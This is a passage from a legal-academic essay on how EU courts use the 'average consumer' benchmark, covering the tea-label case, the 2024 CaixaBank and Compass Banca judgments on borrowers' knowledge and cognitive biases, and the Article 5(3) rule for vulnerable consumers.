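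The Court of Justice answered no. It repeated, citing the jam case, that consumers whose decisions depend on a product's composition first read the list of ingredients. But it added that a correct and comprehensive list may sometimes fail to correct a false impression created by the rest of the label. The Court told the German judges to examine the whole label, including the position, size, colour and font of its words and pictures, and its punctuation. They then had to decide whether the label might mislead the average consumer.

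The European Court of Justice did not say whether it still thought that buyers read the list. It may have imagined an attentive buyer who reads "natural flavouring with a taste of vanilla", looks again at the vanilla flowers and the seal, and wrongly concludes that the flavouring comes from vanilla. Or it may have accepted the German judges' view that someone who sees raspberries on the front of a box has little reason to check for them on the side. The difference would matter if a producer pictured raspberries and wrote "contains no raspberry" in the list. A buyer who read the list would know the truth, so a court could easily find the box misleading only if it accepted that buyers often don't read the list.

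Purnhagen and van Herpen see the tea judgment as a move away from earlier case law and towards the findings of behavioural science. Purnhagen's *More Reality in the CJEU's Interpretation of the Average Consumer Benchmark* (2017) likewise describes the Court as departing in practice from a strict use of the 1998 formula. This may be right, but a smaller change would also explain the result, because the cases differ. A list of ingredients can clarify a vague phrase like "naturally pure", but it has to contradict a picture of raspberries, which suggests something specific. The jam also came from another member state, so a ban would have obstructed trade, whereas a German company sold the tea in Germany and the Court did not discuss any obstacle to imports.

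### Whether the benchmark describes or prescribes

Incardona and Poncibò had criticised the average-consumer standard more generally eight years before the tea judgment. They argued that it assumes consumers have the information they need and use it rationally. Drawing on cognitive psychology and behavioural economics, they concluded that both assumptions are too demanding and that the standard has little to do with how individual consumers behave. They conceded that it is somewhat useful, since it gives firms and judges a tool for assessing sales practices and avoids paternalism, but thought courts should interpret it more flexibly or abandon it.

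Some of Incardona and Poncibò's best examples come from the Court's trade mark cases. When judges decide whether buyers might confuse two brands, they use the same average-consumer formula but expect much less of the buyer. In *Lloyd* (1999), a dispute over shoes, the Court said that the average consumer can rarely compare two marks directly and has to rely on "the imperfect picture" he has kept in his mind. In a case about tablets for washing machines and dishwashers, the Court upheld a finding that consumers pay little attention to the shape and colour of such everyday goods. Incardona and Poncibò find it ironic that the UCPD applies mainly to consumer goods, since in trade mark law the average consumer may overlook the details of those same products.

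This difference would be hard to defend if the standard only described shoppers, because someone buying dishwasher tablets is equally observant whether the lawsuit is about a slogan or a trade mark. Duivenvoorde suggests that the difference comes from the purpose of the rules. Trade mark law mainly settles disputes between competitors, whereas consumer law must also establish how much responsibility buyers should bear for their own choices.

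The Danish legal scholar Jan Trzaskowski, quoted by Duivenvoorde, says that if the actual average consumer is not reasonably observant and circumspect, a court has to "lift the benchmark to represent one who is". The standard is then higher than the real average. Suppose that 40 out of 100 tea buyers read the list of ingredients and 60 rely on the pictures. A court concerned with how the typical buyer behaves will consider how the 60 understand the box. A court that regards reading the list as part of being reasonably observant will consider how the 40 would understand it, and may allow the box even though it misleads most of the people who buy it.

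This argument works only if "reasonably" means something different from "normally". If a reasonably observant person is someone who pays as much attention as people usually do, the average buyer meets the standard by definition and doesn't need to be raised to it. Duivenvoorde thinks the choice of "reasonably" over "normally" may point to desired behaviour, and concludes that the case law as a whole reflects desired more than actual behaviour.

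Defenders of the Court can accept all this and reply that the critics have misunderstood the standard's purpose, which is to set what a trader may expect of buyers. On this view, evidence that many buyers fall short would no more refute the standard than evidence of speeding refutes a speed limit. Two Advocates General have expressed a similar view. Geelhoed, in a 2003 opinion quoted by Incardona and Poncibò, took the formula to presuppose that a consumer always looks at the label before buying a product for the first time and can judge the value of its information. Trstenjak wrote in 2010 that the consumer should be able to recognise the potential risk of certain commercial practices and act rationally.

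The reply is sound up to a point, because any rule about whom the law protects involves a choice about how much care to demand of consumers, and experiments can't settle that choice. It is also fairly convincing for the jam, because the buyer can turn the jar round, and looking for pectin is a much smaller burden on him than a separate German label would be on the producer.

The demand for care is harder to justify for the ice-cream wrapper. It makes sense if people can meet it by taking more care, but research on anchoring suggests that motivation and warnings do little to remove the effect. If buyers cannot help being influenced by the band, expecting them to resist it will not make them more careful, and they, rather than the trader, will bear the consequences of the mistake. Just over half of the students with the original coffee pack reported the figure correctly, and those who did still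 pictured too much coffee. This weakens a reply the Court's defenders could make, that a buyer need only read the figure and rely on it.

The UCPD also requires courts to answer a causal question, whether a presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer and change his decision. Even if a court stipulates that this consumer is attentive, it still needs evidence, or at least a sound guess, about how a coloured band affects attentive people. The coffee experiment is more useful here than its unrepresentative sample suggests, because educated students who examine a pack without distraction are quite close to the buyer the Court has in mind. If even they overestimate the volume, the presumption is doubtful even for the kind of buyer the Court assumes.

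Evidence about real buyers therefore matters even if the standard is a demand, because it can show whether people are able to meet the demand and what happens to those who do. Purnhagen and van Herpen want courts only to treat experiments as one consideration among several, weighed according to their quality. They do not claim that a finding about consumers should override the interest in free trade. The European Court of Justice had already left some room for such evidence when it allowed surveys in the egg case.

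The European Commission went further in its 2009 guidance on the UCPD, calling on authorities to take account of recent findings, including those of behavioural economics. The Commission also considered trade mark law's more realistic assumptions relevant to unfair practices. Duivenvoorde doubted that the case law supported this. Neither the ice-cream judgment nor the tea judgment settled whether a national court must take such research into account, and the Italian judges in Compass Banca's case eventually asked the Court about this.

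## Two lending cases of 2024: changing knowledge and cognitive bias

In July 2024 the Court of Justice ruled on a lending dispute between Spanish banks and their mortgage customers. The case raised the question of what the average consumer knows, and whether a court may assume that he knows more in one year than in another. In November the Court answered the Italian judges, whose lending case was about how the average consumer thinks.

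### How the benchmark reached loan contracts

The Spanish dispute concerned a contract clause, so it was governed by a 1993 directive on unfair terms in consumer contracts rather than the UCPD. Under that directive, courts do not enforce a standard term that unfairly tilts the contract against the consumer. However, they may not review the fairness of terms that set the price or define the main subject of the contract if those terms are written in plain, intelligible language. Whether a price term is enforced can therefore depend on whether customers could understand it, and a court has to decide what sort of customer to imagine.

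The Court of Justice used the average consumer as its benchmark in *Kásler*, a Hungarian case of 2014. A couple had taken out a mortgage denominated in Swiss francs. The bank converted the sum it lent into francs at its buying rate but used its higher selling rate to calculate the instalments, which the couple paid in Hungarian forints. The Court held that such a term must be more than grammatically clear. The national court had to ask whether an average consumer would have noticed the difference between the two rates and could have assessed what it might cost.

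Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, give *Kásler* as an example of how the benchmark spread from the UCPD to the rest of EU consumer law. They also cite a 2020 article in which the consumer lawyer Joasia Luzak criticised its "steady creep" into the rules on mandatory information. The concern is understandable. Advertising addresses the public, so a court needs a typical member of the public to judge it by, but a bank owes its explanation of a loan to the person who signs. If the court only asks whether an average consumer would have understood the explanation, a borrower who did not understand it may have no remedy, even though the bank was required to explain the loan for his benefit. Banks can reply that they use the same forms for thousands of customers and can't write a separate one for each.

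### One average borrower for 101 lenders

Many Spanish mortgages had a variable interest rate, made up of a fixed margin and a reference rate such as Euribor, which tracks what banks charge each other. A "floor" clause set a minimum for the borrower's rate. For example, a borrower might pay Euribor plus one percentage point, with a floor of 3 per cent. While Euribor is at 4 per cent, he pays 5 per cent and the floor makes no difference. If Euribor drops to 1 per cent, he pays 3 per cent instead of 2. His rate can rise again, but he gains nothing if Euribor falls further.

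Twelve-month Euribor fell from more than 5 per cent in mid-2008 to little more than 1 per cent in early 2010, but many borrowers' payments stopped falling with it. In 2010 ADICAE, a Spanish association of bank customers, started a collective action to make lenders stop using floor clauses and repay what they had collected through them. The action eventually covered 101 financial institutions, and 820 consumers joined it individually. When the case reached the Spanish Supreme Court, the judges doubted whether they could assess so many contracts together. The lenders had worded their clauses differently and used them for many years. Their customers included people who had taken over a property developer's loan, young buyers on special schemes and people who worked in finance.

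The Court of Justice replied in *CaixaBank* on 4 July 2024 that a national court may carry out a single collective examination if the lenders belong to the same economic sector and use the same or similar terms. That court then looks at each lender's standard practice, meaning the forms it used and the information it normally gave, rather than what a particular clerk told a particular borrower.

The lenders' strongest objection was that no single consumer could represent such a varied group. The Court treated that variety as the reason to use a fictional consumer. The national court imagines one abstract borrower and asks how he would have understood the clause overall. Emiliou quotes a similar point by Advocate General Medina, who advised the Court in *CaixaBank*. She called the average consumer a legal fiction that serves to "reduce to a common denominator situations which are very varied".

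This is a reasonable way to judge a lender's forms, but it is crude when applied to individual borrowers. If the average consumer would not have understood a clause, the bank is treated as having failed to inform even a notary who understood it perfectly. Conversely, an inexperienced buyer who needed a fuller explanation is treated as adequately informed if the average consumer would have been. The UCPD slightly reduces this problem with its targeted-group rule, under which a court judges a practice aimed at young buyers by the average young buyer, but the 1993 directive has no such rule.

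A single abstract borrower can represent many people, but it is harder for him to represent borrowers across many years, because what they know changes. In May 2013 the Spanish Supreme Court held in another case that the floor clauses of several banks were not transparent, and the press reported this widely. Someone taking out a mortgage in 2006 had little reason to look for a floor clause, but a borrower in 2015 might well have asked about one.

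The Court of Justice therefore let the presumed level of attention and information change over time. National courts have to assess a clause from the position of someone signing it at the time, and what a typical borrower could know then may differ from what he could know ten years later. They may take into account an objective event or a well-known fact that has changed the average consumer's overall perception of a clause. The Court gave new legislation and widely discussed court rulings as examples. It left the Spanish judges to decide whether the fall in interest rates or the 2013 judgment had made borrowers more alert.

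As a result, a court could find the same clause opaque in a 2006 contract and clear enough in a 2015 one, even though the bank had changed neither the wording nor the explanation. This makes sense if the aim is to find out whether the clause surprised borrowers, but less sense if the aim is to get banks to explain their products, because a bank then benefits from the bad publicity that its own clauses caused. Borrowers who don't follow the news also lose protection once most others have heard about the problem. The Court limits this effect somewhat by requiring a bank to point to an identifiable event from which borrowers could have learned about floors.

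### A loan, a policy and a week to think

Compass Banca's customers signed for a loan and an insurance policy at the same sitting. Bartolini (2025), in *Il “consumatore medio” in crisi di identità*, calls this fairly common, so the ruling matters to many other lenders.

The Italian competition authority opened its investigation in September 2018. The lender offered to make it clearer that the insurance was optional and to let every customer cancel it without affecting the loan. It refused the seven-day gap between the signatures, partly because its competitors would not have to observe one.

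Emiliou's opinion mistakenly gives 2 April 2019 as the date on which the authority prohibited the practice and imposed the €4.7 million fine. According to the judgment (Corte di giustizia dell'Unione europea, 2024), the authority rejected the lender's proposals on 2 April, confirmed the rejection in July, and prohibited the practice and fined the lender on 27 November 2019. Hinrichs and De Hert also give the November date, and add that the authority considered borrowers' need to get money quickly when it assessed how serious the infringement was.

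On appeal, the Council of State asked the Court of Justice to choose between two models of the buyer. The first was the *homo economicus* of classical economics, who collects the relevant information, works out the consequences of each option and picks the best one for himself. The second came from the theory of bounded rationality, which the economist Herbert Simon set out in the 1950s. On this theory, people have limited attention, memory and time, so they decide with incomplete information and don't fully process what they have.

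The Italian judges were particularly interested in framing, a cognitive bias that makes people choose differently when someone presents the same options differently. Cognitive biases are mental shortcuts that lead people astray in predictable ways. The judges suggested that such findings called for more consumer protection, since sellers could exploit these biases.

Bounded rationality and bias are not quite the same. A borrower with limited time may be sensible to skim a forty-page contract, since reading every page might not be worth the time. His mistakes might favour either him or the seller. A borrower who takes the insurance because the clerk has laid the two contracts side by side makes a mistake that favours the seller. This second kind of mistake is a much better reason for legal protection, because a seller can cause it deliberately.

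It is also not obvious that the borrower in this case suffered from a framing bias. The authority complained that customers believed they could not get the loan without the policy, which is a false belief about the terms on offer. Someone who reasons perfectly could form the same belief if nobody told him that the policy was optional and he saw both contracts on the same desk. Framing in the psychologists' sense would mean that a customer knew the policy was optional and still chose it because of how the lender had presented it.

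### Emiliou's flexible consumer

Emiliou advised the Court to reject *homo economicus* as the standard. He noted that neither the UCPD nor the Court had ever used the term. In his view, the average consumer can act rationally in some situations and has bounded rationality in others, for example when he buys compulsively or under emotional stress. A national court should consider how complex the field is, what a buyer can be expected to know about the product, and how likely he is to have a cognitive bias.

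Emiliou's main argument is about the word "reasonably", which he agrees with the European Commission does not mean "perfectly" or even "particularly". In his view, the formula does not "raise the bar" for the typical consumer. It is meant only to keep courts from adopting the perspective of someone so careless that protecting him would be disproportionate, and Emiliou calls the resulting threshold quite low. Trzaskowski takes the opposite view, that a court must raise the benchmark if real buyers are less observant than they should be.

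The lender, Compass Banca, had argued that because the UCPD has a separate rule for especially vulnerable groups, everyone else must be able to act rationally in all circumstances. Emiliou replied, correctly, that extra protection for some people does not imply that the rest are invulnerable.

He was less careful when he argued from the UCPD's purpose that the legislature would not have adopted the directive if it had believed that consumers always act rationally. Rational consumers also need protection from lies and threats. If a trader falsely claims that a car has had one owner, a rational buyer will pay too much for it because he has no way of knowing that the claim is false. The directive's existence shows that the legislature thought traders could distort decisions, but it doesn't by itself show that the legislature had cognitive biases in mind.

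The directive's wording gives Emiliou somewhat better support. Its ban on misleading practices covers correct information that a trader presents deceptively, which would hardly be necessary if buyers processed all such information without error. Emiliou also had to deal with *Deroo-Blanquart*, a case about computers sold with pre-installed software, in which the Court had said that a trader may satisfy the requirement of fairness in particular by giving consumers correct information. He read this as one relevant circumstance among others, not as a promise that informed consumers would choose rationally.

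### The judgment on the average consumer

The Court of Justice gave its judgment on 14 November 2024. It mentioned *homo economicus* only when restating the Italian judges' question. It then rephrased the question as whether the definition of the average consumer must also take into account that limitations such as cognitive biases distort people's decisions.

The Court began with the consumers the standard does not protect. A practice that breaches professional diligence is still not banned if it can mislead only a very credulous or naive consumer. In *European “consumer” notion*, Luzak (2025) presents this passage as reassuring, presumably because it describes such a small group.

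A few paragraphs later, however, the Court called the average consumer an objective standard that does not depend on what the person in question actually knows. A consumer who is more or less circumspect than average does not meet the definition. The Court took this from a 2023 judgment on contract terms. The benchmark had earlier spread from advertising to contracts, and the Court was now bringing case law back from contracts.

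Many people are a little less careful than average but not very credulous. If a practice misleads only them, the earlier of the two passages suggests that a court can prohibit it, and the later one suggests that it can't. Emiliou's low threshold fits the earlier passage. Hinrichs and De Hert follow the later one and conclude that a practice is not unfair if it only distorts the behaviour of consumers who are less circumspect than average. The Court did not say which passage it preferred, and most disputed practices probably mislead only people in this middle group.

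The Court agreed with Emiliou that predicting the average consumer's reaction "cannot be a purely theoretical exercise" (translated from the Italian). National judges must also take account of more realistic considerations, provided these are compatible with recital 18. This comes close to answering the question the earlier case law left open. A national court may not treat evidence about real buyers as irrelevant just because the average consumer is a fiction, although the Court did not require anyone to commission such evidence.

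Recital 18 states that the average-consumer test is not statistical (*statistica* in the Italian version). In the same passage, the Italian judgment restates the recital but uses *statica*, which means "static". This is probably a slip, because the Court was summarising the recital, but after *CaixaBank* it is also true that the concept is not static.

#### "Reasonably well-informed"

The Court interpreted "reasonably well-informed" narrowly. The average consumer knows what every consumer can reasonably be presumed to know, given the relevant social, cultural and linguistic factors. He does not have to know the details of the particular transaction, because Article 7 of the UCPD requires the trader to provide them. A borrower may therefore be reasonably well-informed and not know that the insurance is optional. If he signs because he does not know this, the practice may have materially distorted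 his behaviour.

This fits *CaixaBank* well. Floor clauses became widely known after years of litigation and press coverage, so a court could eventually presume that borrowers knew about them. Compass Banca's way of combining two contracts was specific to its own offer.

The Italian text also bears on Duivenvoorde's argument from the choice of "reasonably" over "normally", because it says *normalmente informato*, "normally informed", and uses "reasonably" only for how observant and circumspect the consumer is. This suggests that courts should presume the knowledge people usually have but may still expect a certain standard of care. The difference in wording can't settle the matter, because all language versions of EU legislation have equal authority.

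#### "Reasonably observant and circumspect"

On the other two qualities, the Court accepted that a consumer can be reasonably observant and circumspect and still have a cognitive bias. A national court may take the bias into account if someone shows that it can materially distort the behaviour of a person who meets the standard.

The Court supported this with earlier cases. In *Lloyd Schuhfabrik Meyer*, the trade mark dispute over shoes, it had said that consumers pay more attention to some kinds of goods than to others. The citation is significant because the Court was now using its more lenient trade mark case law to interpret the UCPD, as the European Commission had suggested in 2009.

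In *Canal Digital* (2016), a Danish satellite television provider advertised a monthly price prominently and a further six-monthly charge much less prominently. The Court held that this can be misleading if it gives the average consumer a false idea of the overall price. In 2024 it cited the case to show that a trader can suggest a mistaken perception to the average consumer.

In *Wind Tre* (2018), two Italian mobile phone companies had sold SIM cards with internet and voicemail services already active. Buyers had to pay for the services unless they had them turned off. The Court thought the average buyer was unlikely to know about the services without being told, or to have the technical skill to deactivate them. In *Compass Banca*, it concluded more generally that in some fields the average consumer can't understand every element of an offer well enough to make a fully rational choice.

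These cases show convincingly that the average consumer is not *homo economicus*, but they are weaker evidence that the Court had already accepted cognitive biases. The SIM card buyers lacked information and expertise, and even a perfectly logical person may not know how to change the settings on a telephone. The shoe buyers were simply paying limited attention. *Canal Digital* comes closest to showing that the Court accepted biases, because the advertisements did include the additional charge and the provider could expect viewers to give it less weight than the large monthly figure.

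#### "Duly established"

The Court then added that the mere risk that a bias will arise does not make a practice unfair. It must be "duly established" that, "in the particular circumstances of a specific situation", the practice can affect the consent of a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person so much that it materially distorts his behaviour. This condition has received the most attention, and national courts decide whether it is met.

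To meet the condition, the authority has to identify the bias and connect it to the trader's practice. It then has to show that the bias affects people who take reasonable care, since an error that only careless people make would not be enough. Finally, the effect has to be strong enough to change what the consumer decides.

Of the bonus-pack experiments, the one on coffee is good evidence that an oversized band affects attentive people, but the one on gingerbread found no clear effect on what people chose. A court with only these studies could not easily conclude that the band distorts purchases.

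For the loans, the most useful evidence would compare customers who signed both contracts at once with similar customers who were first told clearly that the policy was optional, or who signed for it on another day. If far fewer people in the comparison group bought insurance, the lender's sales method probably made a difference. General research on framing would not show this, because the size of the effect depends on the product, the sum at stake and what the clerk says.

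The Court did not specify what kind of proof it requires. Although "duly established" sounds demanding, an authority need not prove that identifiable customers bought insurance because of a bias. The UCPD prohibits practices that are likely to distort behaviour, and the Court itself wrote of a practice that is capable of affecting consent. Judges could also rely on their own assessment of how the average consumer would react, as recital 18 allows. The threshold depends largely on whether national courts require experiments or accept a reasoned account of how the practice works.

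### Framing, pressure and the seven-day gap

The answer on biases helped the Italian authority less than it may seem, because the authority had prohibited the practice as aggressive. The Council of State asked whether framing an offer so that a choice appears compulsory is aggressive in itself.

The Court of Justice answered no. Like Emiliou, it found that the practice is not on the blacklist. It also found that a joint offer and the lack of time between signatures do not amount to harassment or coercion in the ordinary meaning of those words. That left undue influence, which requires pressure. The Court held that presenting the two offers together does not in itself involve pressure, even if it is likely to create a framing bias.

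The Court took a narrower approach to undue influence than its Advocate General, Emiliou. He thought a trader could exert undue influence by the way it presents an offer, and wanted authorities to give framing particular weight when borrowers are under economic pressure. He considered the customers' need for money, the complexity of the contracts, the joint offer and the short time for signing relevant. He also suggested that a lender who mentions possible illness to a borrower might be exploiting a misfortune. The Court repeated the Italian judges' list of circumstances but did not say that they amounted to pressure.

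The distinction is sensible because a customer who misunderstands an offer has a different problem from one who understands it and feels unable to refuse. Clear information can help the first customer but may do nothing for the second. The Court required some form of pressure, which prevented the ban on aggressive practices from covering every presentation that influences people.

The Court also pointed out to the Italian judges that the practice may be misleading even without pressure. A trader who presents two separate offers together may have to give additional information so that customers do not think they are linked. The Court noted that Compass Banca's customers could easily have thought so, since the policy covered events such as illness that might stop them repaying the loan. The lender maintained that it had informed them properly and given them the relevant documents. The Council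 of State had to decide whether it had.

Five days after the judgment, the blog Recent developments in European Consumer Law published *Who is the average consumer?* (2024). The post points out that the Court used "framing" as the name of the lender's practice, whereas the word normally refers to a cognitive bias. This blurs the analysis a little, because it makes it easy to forget that an authority still has to show that customers misunderstood the offer or chose differently because of the practice.

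The Court distinguished general rules on the seven-day gap from orders against a particular trader. The UCPD does not allow a national authority to require all lenders, as a precaution, to leave time between the signatures, unless national legislation expressly provides for this. Member states may adopt stricter rules for financial services, but they must do so specifically, precisely and clearly, so an authority can't create such a rule by fining one lender after another.

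Once the authority has examined a trader's practice and found it unfair, national law may allow it to order a reasonable gap between the signatures. Emiliou saw no reason why an authority that has to stop an unfair practice should not do so in this way. The Court objected that such an order restricts the trader's freedom to provide services and conduct a business. It therefore allowed the order only if no less restrictive measure would be equally effective, a condition that Emiliou had not proposed. *Who is the average consumer?* questions why the Court weighed these freedoms without mentioning consumer protection, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also recognises.

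This condition brings assumptions about behaviour into the choice of remedy as well. The lender's proposal to telephone customers after a week was less restrictive than a gap between the signatures. Whether it was equally effective depends on whether as many people who don't want a policy would cancel it after signing as would never have signed if they had to come back. The call is the weaker measure if people tend to keep what they already have, but it might work just as well if their main problem is a misunderstanding that a clear explanation removes.

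The Court also found that EU law on selling insurance does not prevent an authority from ordering the gap. That law requires sellers to let customers buy a product without the attached insurance, but it does not regulate whether they present the combination fairly.

The Council of State had also asked whether treating the joint offer as aggressive would force the lender to prove its innocence. The Court did not need to answer, since it had already held that the joint offer was not enough. Emiliou had said that the authority has to prove that a practice is aggressive. Because distortion must also be duly established, the outcome depends on the quality of the authority's evidence.

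### Change or restatement

Lawyers disagree about how much the judgment changed. According to *Who is the average consumer?*, some may say that it contains nothing new, because EU law never equated the average consumer with *homo economicus*, while others may celebrate it as a victory for behavioural economics. The post takes the middle view that earlier judgments recognising buyers' limits used to look like departures from the standard, and that the Court has now presented them as illustrations of it.

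Hinrichs and De Hert call the judgment a cautious update. They regard the Court's recognition of biases in general terms as new, since cases such as *Lloyd* and the tea judgment belonged to special areas of law. This slightly overstates the difference, because *Canal Digital* and *Wind Tre* were both about the UCPD. Emiliou also wrote that the Court had already acknowledged practices that exploit cognitive biases. But the Court had not previously said, in an answer that binds the referring court and guides all others, that a consumer can meet the standard and still have such a bias.

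In practice, the judgment mainly changes what the parties can argue. Before it, a trader could say that evidence of a framing effect was irrelevant because a reasonably circumspect consumer does not fall for one. That no longer works as a general objection. The trader can still dispute, on the evidence, whether the effect occurs among reasonably careful people and whether it is strong enough to change their decisions.

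Poznański's March 2026 commentary, *The bounded rationality of the average consumer*, welcomes this opening but criticises the Court for referring to "limitations, such as cognitive biases" without explaining what else counts as a limitation. Tiredness, poor arithmetic, fear of illness and an urgent need for money all limit people's ability to decide. Some affect nearly everyone at times, while others are close to the characteristics covered by the UCPD's rule on vulnerable groups. A court that counted every such limitation would move the average-consumer benchmark towards the people it was meant to exclude.

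*Who is the average consumer?* presents a similar openness as an advantage. A borrower's decision also depends on circumstances such as complex paperwork and limited time, which research on individual biases tends to neglect. The post also warns against treating the standard as an attempt to copy real buyers as accurately as possible. Judges still have to decide how much protection consumers should have, which behavioural research can't determine.

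Hinrichs and De Hert are more sceptical about the outcome for consumers. They consider the threshold for proving an unfair use of biases rather high and note that the Court did not adopt the Italian judges' suggestion that the danger of cognitive influence calls for greater protection. It also did not consider whether everyone is vulnerable in some situations, an idea that would have changed the standard much more. The Court only widened the range of facts that national judges must consider.

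The ruling's effect now depends on how those judges apply it. In January 2025 Luzak wrote that one would have to follow national courts' application of it carefully. At the end of that year, Hinrichs and De Hert were still unsure whether courts in different countries would agree on when a distortion is "duly established", and expected them to diverge. One court might accept published studies of how people respond to bundled offers, while another might require figures from the lender's own branches. The same loan offer could then be lawful in one member state and unfair in another, even though both courts applied the same definition of the average consumer.

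## The exception for vulnerable groups

The average-consumer standard does little to protect people who are easier to mislead than most. When the Commission proposed the UCPD, the European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body, warned that the directive would lose its protective character under this standard, and the European Parliament shared the concern. Duivenvoorde (2013), in *The Protection of Vulnerable Consumers under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive*, traces Article 5(3), the vulnerable-group rule, to this criticism. When the rule applies, a court judges a practice by its effect on the average member of an especially vulnerable group, so a trader can break the law with an advertisement that would not mislead most people.

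### The conditions of Article 5(3)

The rule covers practices that are likely to distort the behaviour "only of a clearly identifiable group of consumers". The group's members must be particularly vulnerable to the practice or the product because of mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity. The trader must also have been able to foresee the effect on them.

Read literally, the word "only" would defeat the rule in most cases. Suppose a telephone company sends out an offer that looks like a notice of an expiring contract. Many older people with memory problems sign it, but so do some younger people who open their post in a hurry. A court that read "only" strictly could not apply the rule, and the older people would lose their protection because the letter also misled others. Duivenvoorde sees no clear reason for such a result. He thinks the word may simply distinguish this rule from the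 other tests, as the one for practices that do not distort the average consumer's behaviour. Recital 19 of the UCPD repeats the word, which gives the strict reading some support. The looser reading is still more sensible, since a trader should not improve his legal position by misleading more people.

It is also unclear who must be able to identify the group, and how. Age is easy to establish, but nobody can recognise credulous people until they have been deceived. If the credulous group consists of everyone who believed the telephone company's letter, every deceptive practice has its own vulnerable group and the condition excludes nothing. The Court said in *Compass Banca* that the general test does not protect the very credulous, so they depend on this rule.

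The group must be vulnerable to the particular practice or product. Duivenvoorde gives the example of someone in a wheelchair, who is no worse than anyone else at choosing a mortgage. He separates a limited ability to deal with sales practices from greater exposure to them and greater harm from a bad purchase, which people also call vulnerability. Pensioners are at home more often, so they meet more doorstep sellers, and a poor borrower suffers more from a bad loan than a rich one, but neither is necessarily a worse judge of the offer. The rule replaces one imagined buyer with another who understands less or resists less, so it helps only people whose ability to judge the offer is limited.

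On this view, some examples in the Commission's 2009 guidance were badly chosen, such as claims that a holiday resort is accessible to disabled people or that a telephone works with a hearing aid. These claims matter mainly to disabled customers, but even a perfectly alert customer would believe them, so a court can condemn false ones without using the vulnerable-consumer benchmark.

The article lists infirmity, age and credulity without calling them examples, but recital 19 introduces the same characteristics with "such as". Duivenvoorde concludes that courts may protect other groups too. The Commission's 2021 guidance also treats the list as open and includes vulnerability that depends on the situation. But the guidance does not bind courts, and a trader can still argue from the article's wording that the list is closed and excludes grief or debt.

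The trader must have been reasonably able to foresee the effect on the group, but need not have intended to exploit anyone. A company that writes to every household in a country knows that some recipients have dementia, and if that general knowledge were enough, almost every mass mailing would meet this condition. It makes more sense to ask whether the company could have foreseen that this official-looking letter would affect people with dementia differently from other people.

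Once a group meets these conditions, the court considers how its average member would react. For the telephone letter, that means a typical older person with memory problems, who may cope better than the most confused recipient.

The rule ends with a proviso for the "common and legitimate" practice of making exaggerated statements or statements that are not meant literally. If an advertisement says that a lemonade makes people fly, adults know that it won't, but a five-year-old, whom the rule is supposed to protect, may not. Duivenvoorde cites research finding that children begin to understand at about seven or eight that advertisements are meant to persuade them and may deceive them, and that they become more sceptical from about eleven. If only the advertiser's intention determined whether a statement was meant literally, the proviso would remove much of young children's protection. A court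 can avoid this by allowing exaggeration in general but not a particular claim that the trader could expect the vulnerable group to believe.

### When the trader chooses the group

The targeted-group rule in Article 5(2)(b) is simpler because it applies to any group at which a trader directs a practice, vulnerable or not. For toy advertisements between children's television programmes, the benchmark is the average child in the audience. Article 5(3) can only replace the average consumer with a more vulnerable one, but the targeted-group rule can also lead to a more knowledgeable one. For software advertised to accountants, for example, the benchmark may be a buyer who knows more about bookkeeping than the average consumer.

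The test that applies to the telephone letter depends on who receives it and who would misunderstand it. If the company sends it only to residents of retirement homes, the targeted-group rule applies and the benchmark is the average resident. If it goes to every household and the average consumer would mistake it for a notice, the ordinary test is enough to prohibit it, which also protects older recipients. The vulnerable-group rule is needed when the letter goes to everybody and the average consumer would recognise it as an offer, but older people with memory problems would not.

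A practice that harms both vulnerable and average consumers needs no exception, because the average-consumer test already covers it. Practices that harm a vulnerable group and a scattered minority of other people, but not the average consumer, are more difficult, because no test would cover them if "only" is read strictly.

Duivenvoorde points out that it is also unclear what counts as targeting. A programme may have a mixed audience of children and parents, and an advertiser can use a national newspaper for a message that concerns one group. Article 5(3) adds something only when the trader has not aimed at the vulnerable group, so the more broadly courts interpret "directed to", the less they need it.

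### How courts and authorities have protected vulnerable buyers

In 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on advertising for *Runes of Magic*, an online role-playing game that was free to play but charged for extra equipment. The publisher announced a week for improving characters, urged players to take the opportunity to upgrade their armour and weapons, and linked to its shop. The federation of consumer organisations that sued Teekanne over its fruit tea also sued the publisher. The court held that the publisher had breached the blacklist's ban on directly urging children to buy advertised products. It inferred from the informal "du" and the youthful vocabulary that the message addressed children.

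Under Article 5(3), the players' age would have made the group easy to identify, and a game publisher can foresee that children will read its announcements. But adults also play such games and may have bought the equipment for the same reasons, so it would have been hard to show that the practice affected "only" the vulnerable group. Because the court applied the blacklist, it did not have to settle that question or work out how the average child would respond. It still had to decide whom the publisher was addressing, and the use of "du" was fairly weak evidence that it meant children, since German companies often use "du" with adults too.

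In the Compass Banca case, the Italian authority applied the ordinary rules on aggressive practices when it took account of borrowers' urgent need for money. Article 5(3) would have fitted badly unless its list of vulnerabilities is open, because needing money quickly is not an infirmity, an age or a form of credulity. The targeted-group rule fits better, because a lender directs a loan offer at people who want to borrow, and the average member of that group may well need money quickly.

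A third dispute concerned Purely Creative and other companies, which told people by letter and scratch card that they had won something and could claim it by, for example, calling a premium-rate telephone number. The English High Court found in 2011 that these promotions broke the rules. The Court of Justice later held, under the blacklist, that a trader may not make winners pay anything to claim a prize, not even the price of a stamp.

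The people who answer such letters are an obvious group for the vulnerable-group rule to protect, but before the first mailing they have little in common that would identify them. If a company writes again to everyone who replied, it has identified the group itself and aimed a practice at it, so the targeted-group rule applies and Article 5(3) is again unnecessary.

Duivenvoorde uses the English case and a Dutch one from 2009 to illustrate his view that some courts and authorities do not look hard for the right benchmark. Once they feel that a trader has exploited people's weaknesses, he writes, they presume that the trader has distorted the average consumer's behaviour, even though most consumers would not have responded. He sees similar flexibility in the Italian authority's decisions on health advertising, such as one from 2010 about the slimming product Kilocal.

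This helps explain why the vulnerable-group rule has had so little visible effect. Duivenvoorde gives no count of decisions, but more than five years after the UCPD began to apply, he found it difficult to name a clear example of a practice that Article 5(3) covers and the targeted-group rule does not. An authority that relies on Article 5(3) has to prove who belongs to the group, why they are vulnerable and what the trader could foresee. It can avoid this if the practice is on the blacklist, if the trader targeted the group, or if a judge is willing to assume that the average consumer would have been misled too.

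The last of these routes protects people but makes rulings less useful to traders. If a judge says that the average consumer would answer a prize letter, but means that some people would and that the sender knew it, the ruling gives traders no reliable guidance on the next letter. Duivenvoorde admits that this route may not be the most accurate way to apply the text, but considers it necessary if the law is to reach vulnerable people at all.

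### What the Commission's 2016 study found

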